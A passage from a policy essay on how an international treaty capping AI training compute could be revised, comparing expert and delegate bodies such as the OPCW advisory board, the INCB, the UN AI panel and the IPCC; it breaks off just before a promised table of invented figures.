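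Governments nominate the board's members, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* requires them to serve as experts in their personal capacity. They must disclose anything that might affect their impartiality, and the Director-General can then ask them to give up the activity or withdraw from the board's work. The board tries to reach its conclusions by consensus but reports minority views when it cannot. Reporting minority views would suit estimates of algorithmic progress, which vary so widely that a single agreed figure could hide disagreement.

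The board advises on proposed changes to the schedules when necessary, but cannot propose or adopt them. It first considered Novichoks in 2011, while preparing its report for the 2013 review of the convention. It could not then confirm the published claims about them. Some member governments knew more but had no duty to tell the board.

After the Salisbury poisoning, the Director-General asked the board for advice, and it reported within about two months. It identified several families of chemicals that might be relevant, found no commercial source or use for any of them, and recommended that members consider changing the schedules. Three governments formally proposed changes that October.

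The board's request for more information had less success. The Director-General had asked all members to share what they knew, but Kelle found that only Russia publicly acknowledged responding. Russia sent copies of publications and patents it had cited when it suggested that Western states might have invented the agents. The board also recommended giving inspectors and laboratories data to help them identify the new agents. The Executive Council approved adding such data to the OPCW's analytical database in March 2021, almost three years after the board's report. A panel on compute would have the same difficulty getting information without a right to companies' data.

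Money may also limit what the board can do. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), the revised version of the decision that set up the board, commits members to pay for one meeting a year. Any further meetings must cost the OPCW nothing. An annual meeting would not be enough for AI, though it might be for nerve agents.

The Director-General, in consultation with the board, can set up temporary working groups on particular subjects. On the board's recommendation, the Director-General created one to study AI, with a mandate from 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) explains that the mandate lasted one year and that the group combined board members with outside experts from universities, industry and the armed forces. The group was to judge the science and leave political considerations to the Director-General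 and the member states.

The OPCW (2026) published the group's final report, which contains 16 recommendations, in March. The group found that AI could help the OPCW anticipate dangerous chemicals missing from the schedules, but could also help others design toxic chemicals faster and with less expertise. It recommended that the OPCW hire AI specialists and keep monitoring the field, because "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient". The report came out about 14 months after the group began work. At the tenfold yearly rate, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen almost 15-fold in that time.

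The board would be a reasonable model for how a compute review body chooses independent experts, but a poor model for how those experts work. The review body's experts would need to meet several times a year, have a right to see training data from companies, and be able to propose a new cap without waiting for a government to propose one.

### The 2021 vote on nervous-system drugs

Members needed far longer to act on drugs that affect the central nervous system. The convention allows some uses of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and some governments worried that police or soldiers might release such drugs into the air to knock people out. The board warned in 2003 that no one was likely to find a drug with a wide enough margin between a dose that disabled people and one that harmed them. In 2008 it noted that faster drug discovery was producing many new compounds that act on the nervous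 system.

The obstacle was mainly political. Guthrie notes that the negotiators deliberately left "law enforcement" ambiguous as a compromise to reach agreement on the whole text. Australia, Switzerland and the United States eventually led an effort to have members declare that releasing these drugs as an aerosol was inconsistent with law enforcement. The Conference adopted that understanding by vote in December 2021, 18 years after the board's first warning. Russia was among the states that opposed it.

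The members voted on how to interpret the convention instead of using either procedure in Article XV to change its text or schedules. This was quicker than an amendment, which a single opponent could have defeated. But it was less secure, because a state that voted against an interpretation can argue that it never accepted the new limit. Under Article XV, an approved change to the schedules binds every member.

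Members of a compute treaty could use interpretation in the same way. For example, they could decide by vote that a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher. The number in the treaty would stay the same, but developers could do less under it. Outvoted states would probably dispute many such interpretations, so it would be better to give the body explicit power over the counting rules.

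### Whether a compute cap is a technical number

The agenda for the 2019 Conference (OPCW, 2019) called both schedule proposals "technical changes". The label was fair because the schedules determine which chemicals members must declare and inspectors must monitor. The schedules do not define chemical weapons, as the Annex on Chemicals states. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended to harm people or animals, whether or not it is listed.

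In August 2020, less than three months after the new schedules took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on them. The agent combined features of two of the new entries and appears to belong to a family that Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended adding that April. The poisoning still broke the convention, despite the gap in the schedules.

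A compute cap works differently because the number defines what is illegal. If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, a training run just below it is legal even if the resulting model is dangerous. Lowering the cap to 10²³ would prohibit runs that had been legal. A government could reasonably say that the lower cap changes its core obligation and that its parliament should have to approve the change.

A treaty could avoid this problem by copying the structure of the CWC. It would ban catastrophically dangerous AI in general terms and use a compute threshold only to determine which training runs inspectors examined. Changing the threshold would be a technical matter. MIRI's proposed monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is closer to this structure than its proposed cap is. But a general ban would be hard to enforce before training, when nobody yet knows what a model will be able to do.

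It seems better to keep the cap and state in the treaty that the review body may change it. The Annex on Chemicals is a precedent, since the convention names the annex and so does not leave members to argue about whether each change is technical. The Montreal Protocol goes further and lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already controls without another ratification.

If a compute treaty relied on the word "technical" alone, its members would have to decide what the word meant. Under the CWC, the Executive Council considers whether a proposal qualifies, and if there is an objection, the Conference decides. In 2019 the Conference formally found that both proposals to change the schedules met the requirement. In a compute treaty, an outvoted government might see the same process as a way for the majority to expand its own powers.

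Governments might be more willing to give the body this power if the treaty limited it to a range, such as 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, and required an amendment to set the cap outside it. Parliaments would then know the strictest and loosest limits they were accepting. But if training efficiency improved tenfold each year, and the body lowered the cap from the top of the range to keep pace, it would reach the bottom in two years. Any further reduction would need a newly ratified amendment. A wider range would last longer, but parliaments would have to approve cuts whose consequences nobody could yet estimate.

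## Independent experts or instructed state delegates

If a treaty lets a review body change the cap without ratification, it matters a lot who sits on that body. Both detailed drafts of an AI treaty give the seats to government delegates. In other fields, governments often ask experts to judge the technical evidence, but they usually help choose those experts and make the final decision themselves.

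### The case for each

Independent experts can judge the evidence themselves. An expert who thinks training became ten times more efficient last year can say so even if a lower cap would hurt companies in their own country, and can revise the estimate next year without embarrassing a government. State delegates depend on briefings from their governments, and few governments could brief them well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. In a council of 15 delegates, two or three might have analysis from their own governments, and the rest would have to decide whose analysis to trust.

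However, the experts are unelected, and a government that dislikes their conclusions can reject them. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), whose 13 independent members oversee how countries apply the UN drug conventions, told Uruguay in 2013 and Canada in 2018 that legalising recreational cannabis broke the conventions. Both countries went ahead and are still parties to the main convention.

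State delegates can commit their states. When a delegate votes to lower a cap, the delegate's government has already decided that it can accept the result. Delegates also have a better claim than independent experts to decide how much risk a population should run, because voters or parliaments can hold at least some of their governments responsible.

State delegates also negotiate with each other on other matters, so a government might accept a higher cap in return for access to chips or support in an unrelated dispute. Such bargains can also win a reluctant state's consent to a lower cap. A compromise can satisfy both sides in a tariff dispute, but a compute cap set halfway between a safe level and a dangerous one may still be dangerous.

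### Three bodies of experts

Many expert bodies fall between full independence and government control. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, for example, advises the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals that last for years and travel long distances. The committee assesses whether a chemical meets the treaty's criteria and recommends whether to restrict it, but the Conference of the Parties decides.

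The committee's rules in the table come from the Stockholm Convention's *Establishment of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, and its current size from the convention's *POPRC Members*. The UN panel's rules come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) and the panel's own report. The INCB's rules come from the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, as amended.

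| | Stockholm review committee | INCB | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 31 | 13 | 40 |
| Term | Four years, at most two in a row | Five years, renewable | Three years |
| Who nominates | Governments, each designating one expert | The World Health Organization for three seats; governments for ten | Anyone may apply; governments may also nominate; the Secretary-General recommends a list |
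| Who appoints | Conference of the Parties | UN Economic and Social Council | UN General Assembly |
| Are instructions barred? | Not in the terms of reference | Not in so many words, but the convention requires impartiality and "full technical independence" | Yes, each member promises not to seek or accept them |
| Conflicts of interest | Signed declaration before taking part | No post or activity that could impair impartiality | Disclosure on nomination and throughout the term |

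How members are chosen may matter as much as the promises they make. In the Stockholm system, the government whose turn it is designates one person and the Conference confirms the appointment, so other governments have little chance to choose a more independent candidate from the same country. For the UN panel, the Secretary-General had about 65 applicants for every seat. The OPCW's board lies in between, because the Director-General chooses among government nominees.

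The Stockholm Convention also gives governments the primary responsibility for compliance with its conflict-of-interest rules, though members declare their interests. Originally, only the Conference could rule on a member's case. InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, reproduces a quicker procedure that the committee later recommended. The committee would discuss conflicts in closed session before each meeting, and its chair would consult the Conference's president and the convention's executive secretary about whether a member could take part. For a compute cap, a government could not credibly police a conflict that favoured its own companies.

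Only the INCB directly sets binding numbers. Each year governments estimate how much of each narcotic drug they need for medicine and science, and these estimates limit what they may make or import. If a government sends no estimate, the board sets one for it. States have thus let 13 people serving in their personal capacity fix a legal limit. But most of the numbers start as governments' own requests, and most great powers would care more about a chip shortage or losing a lead in AI than about a morphine quota.

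Experts can also deadlock. In autumn 2025 the Stockholm committee had only one new draft risk profile to consider, on a group of dioxins and furans, and could not agree on it. Members wanted more information on how the chemicals' long-range transport was linked to harm to human health. According to IISD, a think tank that reports on environmental negotiations, the next Conference would therefore have no new chemicals to add, for the first time since 2009. The delay may have been scientifically justified, but if a body setting compute caps waited for more data, the wait would loosen the cap.

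### The UN scientific panel on AI

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus in August 2025 to write yearly assessments of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The panel may have no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of appointees, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no.

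The panel won the vote by a wide margin, with 117 states in favor. But it later reported that the United States, the main country that rejected it, had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters. A compute treaty would need US consent, and the 117 votes would be a poor substitute for it.

The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, although the panel can only write reports. An Associated Press story in Inquirer Plus also reports that the United States refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and includes a complaint that the selection was not transparent. A body with power over a cap would presumably meet much stronger resistance, unless the United States had a large part in designing it.

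Ukraine abstained because it objected to one member, Russia's nominee, who it said held a management post at a state-owned bank and had close links to other Russian institutions. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the nominee, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank, which also develops AI models. He made the same promise of independence as the other members, but that promise can do little to reassure a government at war with Russia.

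Governments had also disagreed about how independent the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that technology companies should be kept at a distance. Governments could not settle the details, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would make its rules of procedure.

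The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The OPCW's working group on AI took about 14 months. The panel's example shows that independent scientists can produce an assessment in a few months, at least when they only have to review existing research.

They did so partly by writing a report that reflects a "broad consensus" and that no member had to endorse in full. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this obscures the disagreements the panel is supposed to document. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it treats minority views. Britain had asked for such procedures to be published at the appointment vote. The separate International AI Safety Report,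 which has an advisory panel of nominees from 30 countries, has a written rule that it should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, according to the UK government. A compute body would need such a rule too, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could not review a cap without a new mandate. Its current one limits it to synthesising existing research, without running its own experiments, and excludes military AI. A cap that exempted military training would leave a large gap. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform a session in May 2027, ten months after the first. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, it would fall almost sevenfold between the two sessions, though the panel can publish shorter briefs at any time.

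In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance over the objections of the United States and the European Union. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia proposed the draft, which expressed support for the panel and for the UN's yearly dialogue on AI governance, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The EU had welcomed the panel in February, so it probably objected to the draft's wording or sponsor rather than to the panel itself.

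### Whether independence holds in practice

Judges on the International Court of Justice have stronger formal protection for their independence than most scientific advisers. The court's 15 judges serve nine-year terms, may not hold other professional jobs and must promise to be impartial. If a state in a case has no judge of its nationality on the court, it may appoint a judge for that case.

In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo tested whether the court's judges vote impartially. They analysed votes in dozens of disputes between states since the court began work in 1946. Judges voted for their own country about 90% of the time when it was a party. Such a high rate is hard to explain by the merits alone, since each dispute has two sides.

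The study also found strong evidence that judges favoured countries about as wealthy as their own, weaker evidence that they favoured countries with similar political systems or cultures, and little or no evidence that they followed regional or military alliances. The last finding is somewhat encouraging for a compute body, because it suggests that independent members might not simply vote as rival blocs. But the effect of wealth is a concern, since most of the companies that a cap would restrict are based in rich countries.

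Votes alone cannot show why judges favour their own countries. The judges may sincerely find arguments from home more persuasive, or they may want their governments to support them for re-election. A single non-renewable term would remove only the re-election motive.

National bias would also do more damage in a vote on a cap than in a court case. Usually only one or two of the judges in a case come from the countries involved, and the others can outvote them. A cap affects every country, so every member's home country has a stake in every vote. The members' biases might partly cancel out, but only if the founders chose members from countries with different interests.

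The Stockholm committee faced a similar case over endosulfan, an insecticide. India was the largest producer, and its member on the committee opposed restricting it. The committee outvoted him and recommended a ban in 2010, and the parties agreed to one, with exemptions, the next year. The government-designated expert behaved much as a delegate might have, but the committee still reached a decision because it could vote.

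State delegates are less likely to follow inconvenient evidence, as UNESCO's World Heritage Committee shows. Its 21 member states decide which places belong on the World Heritage List. Two outside organisations assess the nominations, ICOMOS for cultural sites and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) for natural ones. They can recommend listing a site, sending the nomination back for more work, or rejecting it. The treaty requires states to send representatives who are qualified in heritage, but they still speak for their governments.

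*The Politicization of UNESCO World Heritage Decision Making* (Bertacchini, Liuzza, Meskell and Saccone, 2016) compared the advisers' recommendations with the committee's decisions from 2003 to 2012 and found that political influence helped countries get better results than the advisers had recommended. Christoph Brumann, an anthropologist who observed the committee's meetings, sees the 2010 session in Brasília as a turning point, after which members regularly listed sites that the advisers thought were not ready.

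Two decisions by the World Heritage Committee show how other interests can outweigh expert advice. In 2012 ICOMOS advised against an emergency listing of the Church of the Nativity in Bethlehem. The committee listed it anyway, by 13 votes to 6 with 2 abstentions, in a debate that had much to do with the recognition of Palestine. In 2021 UNESCO, with advice from IUCN, recommended putting the Great Barrier Reef on the list of sites in danger. Australia, then a committee member, lobbied against this, and the committee postponed the decision.

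When the committee departs from expert advice, it is usually more lenient, because the country concerned nearly always wants a listing and rarely wants a warning. Other members have little reason to insist on the experts' advice, and each may need the same favour later. Delegates deciding on a compute cap would be under similar pressure if all their countries had companies that wanted to train larger models. But some governments would have a strong reason to object to a cap that was too high, because it could endanger every country, whereas an undeserved heritage listing does little harm to other countries.

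One response is to have both kinds of member. During the negotiations over the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed an advisory council of 40 states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, with working groups below them. This would give governments a role without making them write the science. But the World Heritage Committee also separates experts from delegates, and its delegates can easily ignore the experts' advice. A compute treaty would have to make that harder, for instance by requiring delegates who want a looser cap than the experts recommend to publish their reasons and win a larger majority.

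### How much a majority of experts adds

A group of experts can be more reliable than any of its members. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed why in 1785 with what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose the members vote on a question with one right answer, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

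With 15 experts who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when at least eight of them are. Adding up the chances of exactly 8, 9 and so on up to 15 correct votes gives:

P = Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 8 to 15, or about 0.79

Here C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* experts from 15. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Group of 15 | Chance that the majority is right |
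|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independently | 79% |
| Each right 60% of the time, but all using the same imperfect data | 69% |
| Three blocs of five, each bloc right 60% of the time and voting as one | 65% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independently | 21% |

The second row assumes that a company supplies data to all 15 experts, and that the data support the right answer 70% of the time. Each expert has a 75% chance of being right when the data support the right answer, and a 25% chance when they don't. Each expert is still right 60% of the time overall, but if the data mislead one expert, they probably mislead most of the others too. Adding experts would not solve this, since a majority of even a thousand would be right only about 70% of the time.

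The same problem affects numerical estimates, such as the yearly efficiency gain. If the experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* estimates is only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 15 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the average is less accurate than that of two independent estimates.

Shared data would be hard to avoid. The UN panel reported that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Even invited assessors may face redactions, as METR's did at Anthropic. A review body could reduce the problem by getting data from several companies, running some experiments itself, and having separate teams make estimates before they saw each other's results. All three steps would cost money, and the experiments would also need a lot of chips.

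State delegates create the problem in the table's third row. If five governments follow the lead of one powerful ally, their votes reflect a single judgement. The problem may be worse than the table shows, because the table is based on the assumption that votes reflect beliefs about the evidence.

Filling seats with people who do not know the subject also makes majority votes less reliable. Five specialists who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time. If ten members who can only guess join them, the figure falls to 80%. A body with members from every region would therefore need either to find specialists in every region or to let its specialists settle technical questions first. The UN panel's 40 members include a philosopher, a journalist and an expert on children's rights. Such members suit a panel that covers AI's effects on society, but few would claim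 they could estimate how fast training is becoming more efficient.

The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. Experts who vote on whether the compute needed for a capability fell by half last year may later find out who was right. If a majority of scientists voted to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, the vote would only show how much risk those scientists were willing to take.

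### Finding experts without ties

The people who know most about training frontier models have mostly learned it at a few companies. According to the UN panel, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. US institutions produced 59 of them, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13. Even candidates who don't work for one of these firms may have worked for one before, or may want to later.

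The UN panel accepted some of these ties. Oweke counts four of its 40 members who work mainly for large American technology companies. According to the UN's list, they work at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. No member's biography lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Two members are American and two are Chinese, the most the resolution allows, although several members of other nationalities work at American universities.

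Choosing academics would not remove the problem, since industry also funds much of their research. Government ties are also a concern. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with government backing. An expert in that position may be fair but could find it hard to support a cap that both a former employer and a current funder opposed.

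Tucker and colleagues point out that the report contains no individual declarations of interest, though they do not accuse the panel's members of bias. The report names the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. For comparison, Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review confidential declarations. They recommend that the UN panel publish full declarations and create a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw.

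Publication seems right for a compute body too, but withdrawal would work less well. A member of a medicines committee who has advised one drug company can sit out the decision on its drug. A compute cap affects every frontier developer, so a member with shares in one would have to sit out every vote. It would be better to settle eligibility at the start. The rules could require voting members to give up jobs, shares and consulting work at AI developers before taking their seats, and to wait a year or two after leaving before accepting any again.

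Strict rules would shrink the pool further, so the body would have to make the job attractive. It could offer a full-time salary for a single term of perhaps five or six years, access to data that few outsiders see, and a research budget, but it would still struggle to match frontier companies' pay. The body's founders might have to accept people who left a company several years earlier, whose knowledge would be somewhat out of date, and have current employees keep them informed.

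The Stockholm committee may invite up to 30 experts who are not members, including people from industry, after checking their conflicts of interest. A compute body could likewise question company researchers and let them criticise its calculations, then ask them to leave before its members decided. Companies might still send only people who supported their position, so the body would also need the right to call particular employees and a way to protect those who contradicted their employers.

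Ties to governments are harder to regulate than shareholdings, which an expert can sell. Experts can't easily give up a nationality, and those who plan to return home after their term may worry about offending the government there. An appointing body could at least exclude serving officials, refuse to let a government recall its nominee, and choose from several candidates per country. The limit of two members per nationality also helps keep one country from dominating. But with only 15 seats, two American and two Chinese members would together hold more than a quarter of the votes, and many of the experts best able to judge the evidence would have to compete for those four seats.

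## Selecting scientists and having governments approve their findings: the IPCC

Delegates on the World Heritage Committee can ignore their advisers' findings. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, makes that harder by involving governments in the findings. Scientists write its reports, and government delegates then go through the summary with them line by line until nobody objects. The panel was founded in 1988 and is now preparing its seventh assessment of climate research. It gets rival governments to endorse the same technical evidence, which a body revising a compute cap would also need to do, but the IPCC does not set limits on emissions.

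### How the IPCC chooses its authors

Under the IPCC's (2018) procedures, a report begins with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to produce the report and, if so, agree on its outline, schedule and budget. Some governments use this stage to keep subjects out. In *Governmental Approval*, Kari De Pryck describes governments opposing terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change. A government on a compute body could similarly try to keep distillation or military training runs out of the experts' outline.

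Governments, observer organisations and members of the IPCC's Bureau then nominate authors. The Bureau, a group of scientists elected by the governments, selects from the nominees. It can also choose people who were not nominated but are known for their publications. Each team of authors should cover the range of scientific views, include newcomers and people who have worked on earlier reports, and be balanced by region and gender. It should have at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more.

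For its seventh assessment, the IPCC chose 664 experts from 111 countries, about 18% of the 3,771 nominees. Of those chosen, 46% are women and 51% come from developing countries or countries with economies in transition, up from 44% in the previous assessment. The regional balance looks less even by workplace. *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) reports that 42% of the authors work at institutions in the global south, which is still a record. A compute body would have to decide whether to measure balance by nationality or by employer, since an Indian researcher at a Californian company might add to it only by nationality.

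Governments control much of the supply of candidates. In Britain, for instance, an official in the energy department nominates candidates, according to the UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025). *Order of scientific assessment* notes that some qualified experts never hear about the process and that others live in countries that don't nominate anyone.

The other nomination routes proved useful in 2025, when the US government had largely stopped taking part and a group of American universities nominated US scientists through an observer organisation. A compute body should copy this arrangement, because otherwise a government that disliked the cap could keep its country's best experts out by nominating nobody. The body would need far fewer people than the IPCC, however, and regional balance is harder to achieve in a group of 15 than in one of 664.

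### Review, acceptance and approval

Other experts review the authors' first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Governments then have at least another eight weeks, unless the panel decides otherwise, to submit final written comments on the summary. Each government must combine its comments on a report into a single set. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot also be its authors and who help ensure that the result is balanced. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses.

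These three rounds alone take about 24 weeks, which is too slow for a cap that may need revising several times a year.

Governments endorse the finished texts in three different ways:

| Form of endorsement | What governments do | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line | Full reports of the three working groups |
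| Adoption | Go through the text section by section | The longer part of the synthesis report |
| Approval | Discuss and agree on every line | Summaries for policymakers |

Acceptance leaves the authors in charge of their chapters. Working group reports are too long for delegates to rewrite in a meeting, and each carries a notice that governments have accepted it "but not approved in detail". Approval is much slower. The procedures allow five to seven working days for a synthesis report, which has a summary of only five to ten pages and a longer part of 30 to 50.

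The authors have the most power over statements that contradict their research, because the summary must be consistent with the full report and they can refuse a sentence that misstates it. But the procedures only require that each chapter's lead authors "be consulted" about consistency, and do not give them an express veto. The authors also have no good way to save a true sentence that governments want to remove, because the summary can still be consistent with the report without it. After acceptance, authors may change a chapter to match the approved summary, though they must list the changes in writing.

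Formally, one government cannot stop a report. Under the IPCC's principles, members must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the dissenters explain their views and can have them recorded. According to slides by the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, published by the scientists' network ENSSER (2025), lead authors must also record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. In practice, governments rarely use the rule on dissent to override an objector, and a determined delegation can usually get a sentence changed or dropped.

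### What approval does to the text

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of Working Group III's report, which covers ways to limit climate change. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed each group's emissions. Emissions had grown fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several developing countries feared that others would use the grouping to demand more of them. The delegates cut the figures from the summary, but the full report still includes them.

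Some of the report's authors disagreed in *Science* that July about what had gone wrong. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of information that policymakers needed, and called for more serious research on how to group countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied that the choice of groups was never neutral. A chart that groups countries by income can lead readers to different conclusions about who should act than a chart of emissions per person or of emissions since the industrial revolution. They thought the report's authors should have foreseen this and presented the data in more than one way.

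Both accounts are persuasive. The emissions data were correct, so deleting them made the summary less informative, but the delegates were right that the presentation favoured one side in a negotiation. A compute body would face the same problem if it reported training compute by country. The United States would look like the main source of danger in a chart of total compute, but another country might in a chart of recent growth.

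The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, had a worse experience at the same meeting. He wrote that delegates cut almost three quarters of his part of the summary because they would keep only what made no government uncomfortable. Sometimes one or two countries could get an example removed. He suggested that "Summary by Policymakers" would be a more accurate title, though he did not blame the delegates, who were doing their jobs.

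Other evidence is less alarming. In a 2016 paper in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of the summaries from that assessment with the approved versions and found that the summaries generally became longer during approval. Delegates often ask for explanations and qualifications, which can make a text more accurate as well as more cautious. However, changes in length don't measure how much a deleted figure mattered.

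Governments fight over the summary because other people use it. *Politics of approval* describes how its sentences and figures reach ministers' speeches, news coverage and climate negotiations. This use is also the best argument for approval, because a government that has agreed to every line cannot easily call the findings biased when another government later quotes them. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired Working Group III, defended approval after the Berlin meeting partly because it gives governments a share in the result.

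A newly elected government does not always keep that commitment. The US government helped approve the summaries of the sixth assessment between 2021 and 2023, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international organisations. Approval makes it embarrassing for a member government to reject a finding, but does little to stop it from leaving.

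For a compute cap, the greatest danger is that approval would favour estimates that nobody disputes. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the yearly efficiency gain runs from 2× to 50×. If the remaining probability is split equally between the two ends, the gain has a 90% chance of being at least 2×. Delegates could probably all agree to a sentence giving 2× as a minimum, but might delete the central estimate of 10× as too uncertain. Each sentence left in the summary would be true, but a government that based the cap on them would halve it each year when it should divide it by ten, leaving the cap five times too high after one year.

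### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments must also agree on when the IPCC will publish its reports, and they have failed to at six meetings in a row since January 2024. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of progress every five years, and the next one ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports finished by then. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those resisting, arguing that authors and reviewers need more time.

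At the sixth meeting, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven possible schedules to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the dates:

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
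| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

The schedules for the report on climate science differ by a month at most, and even those for the last report differ by only ten months. Governments have argued about these differences for nearly three years because a report finished after the summit cannot influence its decisions on emissions targets and climate finance.

Opponents of the faster schedules have a reasonable case. India argued that compressed schedules make it harder for scientists from developing countries to take part, and Saudi Arabia noted that many governments have too few staff to review several long drafts at once. Some opponents may also prefer a summit without new evidence on cutting emissions. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive matters more, and under consensus the result is the same either way.

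Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that some countries objected to budget proposals because they seemed to favour a particular schedule, and that the Addis Ababa meeting ended with neither a schedule nor a budget for 2027. The American departure had already put the budget under heavy pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). If governments had still not agreed by the end of December, the secretariat could not have used even its existing money for author meetings.

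Governments met again online from 1 December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December, which Skea called a "severe compromise" (Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session). They put off the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027 (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)). Skea had warned in April that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted to wait have largely won without persuading anyone, because the others could not outvote them.

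The online meeting was also hard for some countries to join. More than 30 African countries had warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part. A compute body that relied on online sessions to act quickly would need to pay for reliable connections, or small states could fairly complain that others had decided without them.

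Under the IPCC's principles, members who cannot reach consensus on a procedural issue are supposed to follow the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow votes. A publication schedule seems procedural, but governments have kept seeking consensus on it, perhaps because a vote could drive the losers out or set a precedent for votes on the science. The rules are also hard to reform. The panel is supposed to review them every five years, but in March 2026 it postponed the latest review to future sessions, according to the IPCC.

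A compute treaty could avoid most of this by fixing the dates of technical reports in the treaty itself and continuing last year's budget until members adopt a new one. Nobody could then delay a finding about training efficiency by refusing to agree on a schedule or a budget.

The absence of the United States would do more damage to a compute body than to the IPCC. Climate scientists publish most of their data, and American researchers can still write chapters after their government has left. A few American and Chinese companies own most of the data on frontier training, and the American companies would have little reason to share theirs with a body their government had rejected.

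### Approving the findings and voting on the number

The IPCC's reports must be relevant to policy but neutral about it. The panel can describe what would happen at 1.5°C and at 2°C of warming, but it cannot tell governments which limit to choose. Governments made that choice in a separate forum, agreeing in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue 1.5°C. A body that revises a compute cap would have to both describe the effects of different limits and choose one, since each review must end with one number. It could still separate the two tasks by having governments approve the findings at one session and vote on the cap at another.

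For the first session, the experts would estimate the risk under several possible caps without recommending any of them. Suppose the treaty listed certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The experts' findings might then look like this, with invented figures:

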